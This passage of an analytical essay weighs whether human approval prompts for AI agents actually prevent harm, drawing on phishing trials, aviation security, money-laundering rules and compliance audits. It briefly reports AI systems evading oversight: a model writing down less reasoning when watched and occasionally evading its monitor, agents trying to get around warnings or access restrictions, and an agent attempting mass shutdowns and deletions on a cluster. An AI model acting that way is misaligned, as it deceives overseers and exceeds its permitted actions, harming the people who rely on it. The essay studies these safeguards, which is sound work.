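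A better display could suggest what to test, but understanding the result takes skill. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and beginners 17 percent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. There were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, so the exact percentages mean little. Still, the pattern is worrying for approval prompts, because an agent lets beginners attempt work they can't evaluate.

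After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how they had done. Participants then fixed 51 percent of the hidden defects, up from 28 percent. They made extra checks about as often as before, but their checks were more relevant and they interpreted the results better. Feedback probably helped, though practice may have contributed.

The benefit of seeing an agent fail may be brief. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and participants who had already seen a visible failure did no better overall than those who hadn't. If the pattern is real, planting an occasional error, as Mitchell and colleagues propose, might make people more attentive for only a task or two.

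### Phishing training

A phishing email, like a dangerous approval prompt, arrives among many routine requests while the recipient is trying to get something else done. Many organizations send employees simulated phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. They do this partly to satisfy regulators and insurers, so if the training doesn't work, it is a good candidate for compliance theater.

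*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large US health system. Over eight months, the health system sent simulated phishing emails to all five groups. Employees who clicked a link saw one of four kinds of training, or only an error page if they were in the control group.

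On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The content of the email mattered far more. A fake notice about their Outlook account got clicks from 1.8 percent of recipients, while a fake change to the vacation policy got clicks from 30.8 percent. Training offered almost no protection against the vacation email, the most convincing message. Its click rate was 31.0 percent in the control group and between 29.9 and 32.0 percent in each trained group. By the end of the trial, 56 percent of employees had clicked at least once. Employees who had recently completed the mandatory annual security course did not do measurably better than those who had taken it long before.

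The effect was small partly because few people took the training. Employees saw it only if they clicked, and more than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds. Employees who completed an interactive lesson had 19 percent lower odds of clicking later than those who started one but didn't finish, though they may have been more conscientious to begin with. Ho and colleagues suspect that the lesson itself helped, because people who completed a static page showed no similar improvement. The trial is therefore strong evidence that this common kind of program does little, but weaker evidence that people can't learn to spot phishing.

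An earlier trial had even less favorable results. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. They found that training people after they clicked didn't make them more resistant to phishing and could make them more susceptible.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Informing, simulating experience, or both* (Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues, 2019), a field experiment with 10,929 employees of a Dutch ministry. The researchers randomly assigned whole work units, so that colleagues at neighboring desks received the same treatment. In the control group, 22 percent gave their password to a simulated phishing site. The share was 6 points lower among employees who had received three emails about phishing, and 8 points lower among those who had received one earlier simulated attack and then a message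 explaining it was fake. Combining the two worked no better than the simulated attack alone.

These trials don't necessarily conflict, because they compared different things. The Dutch control group received no simulated attack, while the American control group received one nearly every month and missed only the lesson. Baillon and colleagues also told everyone in the group about the fake attack, not just those who had clicked. Their message reminded people of the danger but didn't explain how to recognize it. Ho and colleagues cite another trial in which warnings about the consequences of failing future tests worked as well as training. These results suggest that a reminder helps more than the lesson.

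The Dutch experiment doesn't show how long the effect of such a reminder lasts. The final test came 40 days after the first simulated attack and 12 days after the last information email. Its message also looked much like the one in the first attack, so some employees may have recognized it.

Studies without an untrained group can make training look much better than it is. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies that made training mandatory after an unsafe click. Over the year, the share of simulated attacks that succeeded fell from 8.5 percent to about 4.2 percent. But success rates for individual emails ranged from 0 to 36 percent, so a change in the mix of emails could explain part of the decline.

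Tóth and colleagues also note that about 70 percent of the people who failed once never failed again, which they attribute to feedback. Chance alone could produce such a result. If everyone had the same 5.1 percent risk on each of ten emails and learned nothing, about 78 percent of those who failed once would never fail again.

The wider literature shows a similar gap between knowledge and behavior. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined the results of 69 studies. Training had a large effect on knowledge and attitudes, at 1.02 standard deviations. The effect on behavior was 0.36 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from -0.09 to 0.80. A company that judges its training by quiz scores could easily conclude that a weak program works.

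Some people are also consistently more likely to click on phishing emails than others. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analyzed 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees over nearly four years in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for those who hadn't. Most of this gap came from lasting differences between people rather than from the earlier click and the lesson that followed it.

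Hydari and colleagues found that training pages that appealed to emotion or clearly urged people to report suspicious messages largely removed the tendency to click again. Pages that marked up the warning signs in the email slightly increased that tendency. The data are observational, but they are a reason not to assume that the most informative page works best.

### Rare threats over months of use

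The experiments partly support the claim that poor results reflect a prompt's design rather than a flaw in approval itself. People approve fewer unsafe actions when a prompt shows where the data came from, where it is going and what the user has forbidden. Of the four conditions for effective oversight, this information mainly improves epistemic access. It helps less when a reviewer runs the wrong check or misreads the evidence, and it doesn't help a reviewer who has stopped reading the prompts.

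Short experiments can't show how many reviewers will eventually stop reading. Half the requests in the four-prompt study were unsafe, and four of the six programming tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* contained a defect. In ordinary work, a programmer may see thousands of safe requests between dangerous ones. At the median speeds in the four-prompt study, someone who answers 40 requests a day would spend about 11 minutes a day with the short description and 22 with the ledger. After a few weeks, that person might skim the ledger or turn it off, and it could then protect less than a short description they still read.

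Something similar seems to have happened with phishing training. Early laboratory studies were mostly encouraging, but the volunteers spent several minutes on the material (about 15 in one case), while employees at UC San Diego Health usually spent a few seconds.

Some improvements do last outside the laboratory. Google's redesigned browser warning changed what people did in everyday browsing, and the employees in Lain and colleagues' study kept reporting suspicious emails over long periods. But reporting has an advantage over approval, because if an attacker sends the same email to thousands of people, one alert employee can warn the rest, while an approval prompt usually has a single reader.

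A convincing test of better prompts would randomly assign programmers to different versions for several months, plant threats at long intervals, and count both the threats they stopped and the safe actions they refused. If the ledger really reduces unsafe approvals from 32.5 to 24.2 percent, a study would need roughly 450 people per version, each facing one planted threat, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic recruited 1,053 testers for its comparison, so a large vendor could run a trial of that size.

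## Losses prevented and what prevention costs

Whether a safeguard is worth its cost depends on how often the threat occurs, how much damage it would do and how much of that damage the safeguard prevents. A guard who catches only one burglar in ten can be a good investment for a warehouse that burglars visit every week, but even a perfect guard is a waste of money if no burglar ever comes. Researchers have estimated these quantities for airline security and for the rules against money laundering. AI companies have published enough figures on harm by agents for a rough estimate of what approval prompts cost and prevent.

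### How many attacks would justify the cost

For terrorism, the hardest of these quantities to estimate is the chance of an attack. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, avoid guessing it. They ask instead how common attacks would have to be for a measure to repay its cost, an approach known as break-even analysis. Their calculation starts from a simple formula:

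net benefit = attacks per year × loss per attack × share of the risk removed − yearly cost

Only attacks that would succeed without the measure count. The measure breaks even when the net benefit is zero, so:

break-even attacks per year = yearly cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of the risk removed)

Officials can then judge whether attacks are likely to be that common. Stewart and Mueller applied the method to three measures meant to stop hijackers from seizing an airliner and crashing it into a target, as they did on September 11.

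| Measure | Yearly cost | Attacks needed to repay it |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary cockpit barriers | $13.5 million | One every 200 years |
| Armed pilots | About $22 million | One every 50 years |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | More than two a year |

A secondary barrier is a light gate that the crew close before opening the cockpit door in flight, for example for a meal or a toilet break. It protects the cockpit for the few seconds that the hardened door is open.

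Dividing each measure's cost by its break-even rate gives the average loss it would prevent per attack, which is about $2.7 billion for the barriers and less than $600 million for the marshals. The marshals cost almost 90 times as much as the barriers but would prevent less than a quarter as much loss per attack.

### Cockpit doors and air marshals

Hardened cockpit doors are also cost-effective. Stewart and Mueller's *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures* (2008) estimates that the doors cost about $800,000 for each life they save, and air marshals $180 million. US regulators typically accept between $1 million and $10 million. These results rest on estimates, quoted in Boing Boing's *Using cost-benefit to evaluate aviation security* (2008), that the doors reduce the risk by 16.67 percent for $40 million a year and the marshals by 1.67 percent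 for $900 million.

Unlike a cockpit door, which protects every flight, air marshals protect only the flights they are on. Stewart and Mueller (2018), in *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, assume a 20 percent chance that marshals are on board but call 5 percent considerably more realistic. Marshals also duplicate some protection that crews and passengers provide for free. Before September 11, people on board cooperated with hijackers because they expected a hijacking to end in negotiations, but now they are likely to fight back.

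The percentages are judgments rather than measurements, and the 2008 results also depend on how often attacks would occur. Working backward from either result gives an assumed toll of about 300 deaths a year without these safeguards, or roughly one September 11 every decade. If attacks were ten times rarer, the doors would cost $8 million per life saved, which regulators might still accept, while the marshals would cost $1.8 billion. The estimates would have to be very wrong for the marshals to be more cost-effective than the doors.

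A government might still pay more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe, as people do when they buy insurance. Stewart and Mueller found that a very risk-averse official would have a 48 percent chance of preferring to keep the marshals even if the yearly chance of an attack were only 1 percent. They add that few, if any, other government agencies are so averse to risk.

### Deterrence

The 2018 study estimates how well 18 layers of security would stop a terrorist group trying to bring a bomb onto an airliner. Stewart and Mueller assume that checkpoint screening, which costs $3.5 billion a year, stops 30 percent of the attempts that reach it. They estimate that all the layers together would stop 93.1 percent of attacks, and that the other layers would stop 90.1 percent without checkpoint screening.

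Without the checkpoint, a terrorist's chance of success would rise from 6.9 to 9.9 percent, an increase of more than two fifths, so the checkpoint is more useful than it first appears. The total also includes luck, since the model assumes that 35 percent of bombs fail and that half of airliners survive an explosion. Without these assumptions, the remaining layers would stop about 79 percent of attacks.

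These figures cover only terrorists who have already decided to attack. The best argument for airport screening is that it persuades many others not to try. A group that has spent months on a plot may abandon it over a modest risk of arrest, especially if one arrest could expose the others. Plotters don't know the true detection rate, and a checkpoint rules out the easiest weapons. A bomb small enough to hide is also harder to build and more likely to fail. When Stewart and Mueller add their estimates of deterrence, the overall reduction in risk rises from 93.1 percent to more than 98 percent, which cuts the remaining risk by more than two thirds.

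Covert testers often get through screening, which is used to argue that it is theater, but deterrence weakens that argument because screening may still discourage real attackers. Deterrence is very hard to measure, though, because a year without attacks looks the same whether the checkpoint scared terrorists away or nobody was planning an attack. Deterred terrorists may also attack a train station instead, in which case screening protects air passengers but not the public as a whole. Cockpit doors, air marshals and passengers who might fight back all deter hijackers, so anyone defending the marshals would have to show that they deter people whom the other measures don't.

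Deterrence is a much weaker argument for approval prompts. It can't prevent honest mistakes, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder. Someone who hides malicious instructions on a web page loses almost nothing when a user refuses the resulting command, and can try again. An agent with a goal of its own might respond to supervision, but perhaps by hiding what it is doing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a new model, describes a test in which telling the model that a monitor would read its reasoning could lead it to write down much less of that reasoning. The model then occasionally evaded the monitor. The case for prompts therefore depends mostly on the actions that people refuse.

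### The end of the shoe rule

Governments seldom withdraw a visible security measure, but in July 2025 Kristi Noem, then the US secretary of homeland security, ended the rule that most passengers at US airports take off their shoes for screening. The rule dated from 2006 and was a response to a terrorist's attempt to set off a bomb in his shoe on a flight in 2001. The department said better screening technology and other layers of security allowed it to drop the rule without lowering standards, and it expected shorter lines.

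This explanation implies that removing shoes once helped screeners find bombs and that newer equipment has made it unnecessary, not that the rule was always theater. Testers could check this by carrying fake bombs in their shoes past the new scanners, once with the shoes on and once with them off. The inspector general examined how well the scanners find threats in shoes, but a key finding is classified.

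The rule's cost is easier to estimate. If a million passengers a day took off their shoes, each lost 20 seconds, and an hour of their time was worth $20, the rule took up about 2 million hours a year, worth roughly $40 million. That is about as much as the cockpit doors cost, but nobody outside the government can say how many more bombs screeners would find with shoes off.

### Money recovered from criminals

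Anti-money-laundering rules are a large corporate example of costly prevention. They require banks and some other businesses to verify their customers' identities, watch for suspicious transactions and report them to the authorities. *Anti-money laundering* (Pol, 2020) estimates that the rules reduce criminal finances by less than 0.1 percent and cost more than a hundred times what authorities recover. According to the underlying figures, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), criminals generate about $3 trillion a year, authorities intercept about $3 billion of it, and businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

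This is an extremely poor return if the rules achieve nothing else, but they may also provide evidence for prosecutions, make laundering more expensive or discourage some crimes altogether. Suppose, as a crude assumption, that every dollar of criminal income represents a dollar of harm. The rules would then have to reduce criminal income by 10 percent to break even. Recoveries account for only about a hundredth of that reduction, so deterrence and disruption would have to provide almost all the rest.

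Nobody has good data on whether they do. In the paper's abstract, which Climateer Investing's *Anti-money laundering* (2021) reprints, Pol warns that the available data are poorly validated. The estimate of $3 trillion is especially uncertain because criminals don't report their income. If the true figure were $1 trillion, authorities would be intercepting 0.3 percent, which is three times the share implied by the $3 trillion estimate but still very little.

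Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, are more cautious. They agree that the system is expensive and seems "far from effective", but emphasize that its effectiveness is hard to measure, and they propose eight principles for improving it. RUSI's *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken*, a commentary from a British security think tank, points out that financial crime persists even as reporting increases. A bank can file more reports each year and satisfy its regulator without hindering criminals. Whether that happens at a particular bank depends on how its program works in practice, which investigators judge in their own ways.

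A log of approved agent actions has a similar weakness, because it doesn't show what the reviews prevented.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has published a comparison of harm under manual and automated review. In May and June 2026, it examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10, and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 0 meant something easy to undo, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a company's production database, and a 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

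Among flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval involved harm of at least severity 7 that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

This evidence is more relevant than a detection rate because it concerns actual harm in people's own work. It also counts against the idea that a person's approval makes a session safe. But it does not show whether auto mode caused the lower figure, which a randomized trial could test.

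The biggest problem is that the percentages describe only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the rate would be 6.3 percent. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, again including all 63, the rate would be 2.4 percent. Auto mode would look much safer despite causing as much harm. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind it flagged, so readers can't rule this out.

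Users had also chosen their own mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. People working on important live systems may have preferred manual approval, which would make manual review look worse than it is. But auto mode users may have given their agents longer tasks, with more opportunities to cause damage. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and those users may differ from others.

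The grader could also be wrong. If it made the same kinds of errors as the auto mode classifier, it would tend to miss the harmful actions that the classifier had allowed. Its results also depended on what counts as explicitly asking, since a user who clicks "yes" has authorized a command but may never have wanted its result. Some actions in the manual sessions may also have run without anyone seeing them, because many users had approved commands in advance with broad rules.

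When Anthropic changed the default in August, it could have produced much stronger evidence by randomly choosing which accounts got auto mode first, then comparing serious harm across all sessions in both groups. The same trial could have tested its claim that teams using auto mode complete about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). That difference may also reflect which teams chose to adopt auto mode.

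### Confirmations in OpenAI's agents

OpenAI's Operator was an agent that used a web browser to shop, send email and make bookings. It asked the user to confirm before it took important actions. OpenAI first tested the model without safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected from users (*Operator System Card*, 2025). The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, and users could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes.

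The other five were harder to undo or potentially serious. Operator sent an email to the wrong person, ordered the wrong food, set a medication reminder for the wrong date and, in two cases, removed labels from many emails at once.

OpenAI says confirmations reduced the risk by about 90 percent, but it doesn't report how many errors remained. If the reduction applied equally to all 13 errors, about one would remain, though this is only an inference from the percentage.

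The estimate also seems to assume very alert users. In a separate test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92 percent of the cases where it should have. If confirmations alone prevented 90 percent of errors, and the same asking rate applied, users would have had to catch about 98 percent of the errors they were asked about. If they had caught only 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's testers did, confirmations would have prevented only about 13 percent of errors. Wrong recipients and wrong purchases are easier to notice than a dangerous shell command, so the true figure could be much higher. But OpenAI doesn't report testing how many errors people caught.

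OpenAI's later reports mostly measure how often the agent asks for approval. OpenAI (2025) found that a new version of Operator asked in 94 percent of the cases where it should have, and every time before a financial transaction. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports an overall rate of 91 percent for Operator's successor, which OpenAI considered an underestimate. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports overall rates of 93 or 94 percent, and 98 to 100 percent for financial transactions. These agents reliably ask before they spend money, but people also have to notice when a purchase is wrong.

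The GPT-6 Astra report has a better comparison of outcomes. OpenAI tested agents in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files. It ran them with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of rules for when to stop and ask the user.

| Model | Bad outcomes without the policy | Bad outcomes with the policy | Prevented per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 12.5 |
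| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 10.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 0.4 |

For the older models, the policy prevented more than half of the bad outcomes. It worked particularly well against unauthorized transactions, which fell from 38.0 to 7.4 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. Overall, the policy stopped one bad outcome in about every 9 runs with that model. GPT-6 Astra had few bad outcomes to prevent, so the policy stopped only one in every 250 runs, a reduction small enough that it could be due to chance. As models improve, each interruption may protect users much less.

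These results don't measure human review either, because an agent that pauses before a forbidden purchase has avoided the bad outcome, at least for the moment, however the user would have answered. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone answered the requests. The tests were also deliberately difficult, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary work.

Refusing an action may not prevent the harm if the agent looks for another way to do it. In a separate OpenAI test, agents met a warning or an access restriction while doing office work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 64 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19 percent. When Codex's automated reviewer had explicitly refused an action, the rates were 5 percent and zero. The stakes in the office-work test were mostly low, but the results are a reason to count harm that follows a refusal as well as the refusal.

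### What it costs to stop one dangerous command

Break-even analysis also works for approval prompts. The following example uses three assumptions and one measured value:

- A programmer, or a team of them, answers 10,000 prompts (assumed).
- Each prompt takes 10 seconds (assumed).
- One of the 10,000 actions is dangerous (assumed).
- People stop 13.6 percent of dangerous actions (the rate among Anthropic's testers).

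Answering all the prompts takes 100,000 seconds, or 27.8 hours. Since people stop the dangerous action only 13.6 percent of the time, they spend an average of about 204 hours (27.8 ÷ 0.136) answering prompts for each dangerous action stopped, or about five weeks of full-time work.

If we also assume that a programmer's time costs $100 an hour, stopping one dangerous action costs about $20,400. Manual review is then worthwhile only if the average dangerous action would cause more damage than that. Deleting a folder that has a recent backup would cause far less. But Anthropic describes an incident in which its own agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs programs. The agent had also prepared deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of expensive chips. Stopping one such action could save enough to cover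 the cost of many prompts, although the classifier stopped this one.

The result depends heavily on how common dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the time required would fall to about 20 hours. In an OpenAI simulation based on 54,218 of its employees' real coding tasks, a monitor flagged seriously unwanted behavior in 73 tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol (about one in 740) and 34 with GPT-6 Astra (about one in 1,600). If each task produced ten prompts, those rates would be about one in 7,400 and one in 16,000 prompts. The assumption of one in 10,000 is therefore plausible, though the flags are a model's judgments and other companies' tasks may be riskier.

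Human review costs more per dangerous action stopped when other safeguards are also in place. Anthropic's testers stopped only 6 of 1,053 dangerous commands that its classifier would have allowed. If people reviewed every action in addition to the classifier, they would spend nearly 4,900 hours for each extra dangerous action stopped, or almost half a million dollars at $100 an hour.

The cost is much lower if prompts appear only before rare, hard-to-reverse actions, such as payments, messages to customers or deletions from a live database. In the last three rows of this table, people see only 100 prompts and spend 30 seconds on each. The 50 percent detection rate is an assumption based on the possibility that people read more carefully when prompts are rare and important.

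| Arrangement | Review time | Chance of stopping the dangerous action | Hours per dangerous action stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, no other safeguard | 27.8 hours | 13.6% | 204 |
| Every action, in addition to a classifier | 27.8 hours | 0.57% | About 4,900 |
| Rare actions, no better detection | 50 minutes | 13.6% | 6.1 |
| Rare actions, 50% detection | 50 minutes | 50% | 1.7 |
| Rare actions, 50% detection, but one dangerous action in five never triggers a prompt | 50 minutes | 40% | 2.1 |

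Most of the saving comes from asking less often. Even if people were no more attentive than Anthropic's testers, the time required would fall from 204 hours to about six. At $100 an hour, a prompt would then be worthwhile for any action whose average damage exceeded about $600.

The calculation leaves out some drawbacks of prompts, including the time an agent spends waiting, the programmer's broken concentration and the safe actions that people wrongly refuse. It leaves out some benefits too, such as noticing early that the agent has misunderstood the task. Fewer prompts would also reduce most of the omitted drawbacks.

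However, selective prompting can have a low cost per dangerous action stopped and still stop fewer dangerous actions than reviewing everything. If only one dangerous action in ten triggered a prompt and people caught half of those, they would stop 5 percent of dangerous actions. Reviewing everything would stop 13.6 percent. Under these assumptions, selective prompting stops more only if at least 27 percent of dangerous actions trigger a prompt.

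Asking before irreversible actions should be easy for payments, since OpenAI's agents already ask before nearly all of them. It is much harder for a command like `npm run analyze`, whose name gives no hint that the script sends data to an outsider. A system that prompts only for obviously irreversible actions would run that command without asking, so the user would need a sandbox or a classifier to stop the theft.

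## How investigators and auditors tell a working program from a paper one

A company may tell customers that a person approves every risky agent action, but it will seldom have a detection rate to prove that the approvals protect anyone. An outsider can still inspect the control by comparing the company's claims with its practice. Inspectors read the policy, examine records, interview staff and try to get around the control.

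A "paper program" is a corporate compliance program that exists in documents but doesn't work in practice. Inspectors struggle to spot one because documents are the easiest evidence for them to collect and for a company to produce.

### Three questions for prosecutors

When US prosecutors decide whether to charge a company and how severely to penalize it, they consider how effective its compliance program was at the time of the offense and how effective it is now. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) gives them three questions to ask:

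1. Is the program well designed?
2. Does it have the resources and power to function?
3. Does it work in practice?

To judge a program's design, prosecutors ask how the company identified its risks, whether it gives the largest ones the most scrutiny, and whether it revised its rules after earlier misconduct. The company can't answer some of their questions with written policies alone, such as whether training has changed what employees do and whether it has tested its hotline by following a report from start to finish. Prosecutors also ask whether "gatekeepers", such as people with the authority to approve something, know what misconduct to look for, and when and how to raise a concern. A programmer who approves an agent's commands does a similar job, and will do it badly if nobody has explained what a malicious command might look like.

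To judge whether a compliance program has enough resources and power, prosecutors look at how managers behave and at the compliance staff's rank, independence, budget and access to the data they need. They also examine pay and discipline, since a bonus plan can undermine a code of conduct. Appel (2026) reports in *ECI-CW TPRM 2026* that A. Tysen Duva, head of the department's Criminal Division, called it critically important for boards and top executives to approve ample resources for compliance.

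Prosecutors judge whether the program works in practice by asking how the misconduct came to light, who investigated it, whether the investigators found the root cause and what the company then changed. Audits and tests from before the misconduct are especially useful, because the company had less reason then to prepare for a prosecutor.

The September 2024 revision added questions about AI, which an official announced in a speech published on CLS Blue Sky Blog as *DOJ Announces Revisions to Corporate Compliance Guidance*. Prosecutors now ask what controls keep AI to its intended use and what standard of human decision-making the company measures it against. They also consider whether a company is vulnerable to schemes that use AI to generate false approvals and documents. The Justice Department has since added to this guidance without replacing it. A department-wide enforcement policy issued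 in 2026 still expects root-cause analysis and effective, risk-based programs, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First Ever Department Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

### A discount for an effective program

The federal sentencing guidelines reduce the fine for a company with an effective compliance program. A court sets a base fine that reflects the seriousness of the offense, then multiplies it by a range that depends on the company's "culpability score". Each company starts with 5 points, and an effective program removes 3. With no other adjustments, this lowers the multiplier range from 1–2 to 0.4–0.8. For a base fine of $10 million, the range of possible fines falls from $10–20 million to $4–8 million.

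The discount creates the problem Krawiec described, because a company can copy the outward signs of a working program. If a code of conduct, an online course and a hotline number earn the same 60 percent discount as a program that stops profitable misconduct, the paper program is more profitable.

But courts almost never grant this discount. The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2022 that only 11 of the 4,946 organizations sentenced since 1992 had received it. Most of the others had no compliance program. Companies with persuasive programs may never reach sentencing, because prosecutors can decline to charge them or agree to a settlement. A paper program is therefore most valuable if it convinces a prosecutor, who may have to judge it from evidence the company supplies.

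### Wells Fargo's sales practices

Wells Fargo had a code of conduct, ethics training, a hotline and internal investigators while its employees opened accounts that customers had not requested. In 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations. It admitted that between 2002 and 2016, pressure to meet unrealistic sales goals had led thousands of employees to provide millions of accounts or products without consent or under false pretenses. The settlement predates the 2024 guidance, but the public record is detailed enough to apply the three questions to the bank.

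The design was poor because the bank's rules prohibited fake sales, but its sales goals pushed branch employees toward them. A prosecutor who read only the ethics policy would have missed the cause, which was in the sales plan.

The program also lacked power. A 2017 investigation for Wells Fargo's independent directors found that control functions were decentralized and deferred to the business they were supposed to check. The branch division's risk officer reported mainly to the division's head. That year, the Labor Department ordered the bank to reinstate a manager who lost his job after reporting suspected fraud to his superiors and the ethics hotline. The bank disputed the order.

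In practice, the program did catch people. The bank fired about 5,300 employees for improper sales practices over roughly five years. It could have presented those firings as evidence of a strict program, and each one may have been justified. But the bank had known about the problem for much longer. An internal report had counted 63 cases of sales "gaming" in 2000 and projected 680 for 2004. Managers blamed individual employees and kept the goals that encouraged the gaming. The department's question about root causes would have exposed this failure, which a count of dismissals would have hidden.

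The bank's proactive monitoring was also narrow, referring employees for investigation only if their activity was in the most extreme fraction of a percent. Monitoring set this way produces a few very solid cases but reveals little about how common the misconduct is. A list of the agent commands that reviewers refused has the same limitation.

### Reconstructing what an agent did

On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for judging compliance programs at companies that develop or use AI (which the department now calls "Super Intelligence"). *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes the price in a supplier's contract, emails the supplier and books the order overnight, with no employee at the keyboard. If the deal leads to an investigation, prosecutors should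 ask whether the company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed, decided and did, and of what the system did.

Prosecutors may also ask whether independent staff can reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies. They should examine whether it was reasonable to choose zero data retention, under which the AI provider doesn't store prompts and outputs. When a company delegates work to AI, they look at what the company permitted, who was responsible for oversight and whether the controls were reasonable given the risks.

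A typical approval log would contain only part of what an investigator needs to reconstruct a decision. An entry that reads "approved, 23:04" with an employee's name shows who agreed and when. The investigator also needs the text on the screen, the exact command that ran and the change it made. For `python3 setup.py`, that includes the contents of the script when it ran, because the agent may have edited it afterward.

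The memo creates no new legal duties and doesn't prescribe how to keep records. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) quotes its warning that technical permissions and instructions to "follow the law" don't establish effectiveness by themselves. The memo also allows credit for a program that fails to prevent misconduct, especially if the company detects the misconduct in time to repair the damage and report it. A good record of approvals could therefore help a company with prosecutors even if the approvals never stopped anything. The record could also hurt the company if, for instance, it shows one employee approving hundreds of payments a few seconds apart.

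### Behavior detection at airports

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked a more basic question about an airport program, whether there was any evidence that its method could work. The TSA had trained officers to watch passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception and to pick some of them for extra screening. It had spent about $900 million on the program between 2007 and 2013.

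In 2010, GAO reported that at least 16 people later connected to terrorist plots had traveled through airports with behavior detection, on at least 23 occasions. This is weak evidence against behavior detection, because someone who isn't carrying out an attack that day may have no reason to look nervous.

GAO's 2013 audit was more damaging. It drew on four reviews covering more than 400 studies, which found that people detect deception at or slightly above the rate expected by chance. The rate at which officers selected passengers also varied widely between airports, so officers may have been applying the same signs differently. A Department of Homeland Security study found that behavior detection did better than random selection, but GAO found problems with the study's data and design. GAO recommended limiting the program's funding until the TSA had scientifically validated evidence that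 the signs could identify passengers who pose a threat, but the department disagreed.

The TSA then revised its list of signs and gave GAO 178 sources to support it. GAO reported in 2017 that 175 of them contained no valid evidence for the specific signs. Many were news articles, opinion pieces or presentations. The TSA had no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 signs. By then it had reduced the number of specialist officers, and it later made behavior detection part of the ordinary screener's job.

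GAO placed the burden of proof on the agency that was spending the money, and did not itself prove that the signs were useless. It also checked whether each source supported the specific claim. Without that check, a list of 178 references would have looked impressive. A vendor that defends approval prompts by citing general research on human oversight should face the same scrutiny, since a study of radiologists or pilots may have little bearing on whether a programmer notices a stolen password in a shell command.

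### What a SOC 2 report attests

Companies that sell software often use a SOC 2 report to show customers that they are secure. An independent accounting firm writes the report under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The software company describes its system and controls, and the firm gives an opinion on them. Every report covers security, and a company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the integrity of its data processing.

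A Type 1 report gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often three to twelve months. A customer who wants to know whether a control works in practice should therefore ask for a Type 2 report and read its list of exceptions as well as the opinion.

Even a clean Type 2 report does not guarantee that the system is secure. The company chooses its own controls to meet the standard's general criteria, and the auditors test those controls, usually on a sample. Suppose a company states that a person approves every change an agent makes to its live systems. The auditors pick 25 changes at random and find an approval for each. If 11 percent of all changes had no approval, the sample would still have about a 5 percent chance of missing them all.

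A larger sample would fix that problem, but it wouldn't show whether the approvals did any good, since careful and careless reviewers can leave the same record. In either case, the auditor could truthfully report that the control operated as described. If the company describes the control only as a person approving each change, the auditor doesn't test the quality of that person's judgment.

An attestation also depends on genuine evidence. In 2026, Delve, a startup that sells software to automate compliance work, was accused of supplying customers with fabricated evidence. Delve denied wrongdoing and said that independent auditors issue the final reports. The allegations are not findings, and they don't show that any particular customer had poor security. But the dispute concerns a real weakness in how these reports are produced. The company under audit pays for the report, it may gather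 the evidence with a tool marketed as fast, and the customers who rely on the report rarely see the underlying records. An auditor can reduce this risk by taking records directly from the live system, or by asking for an action that should fail and checking whether it does.

### Laws that require a human overseer

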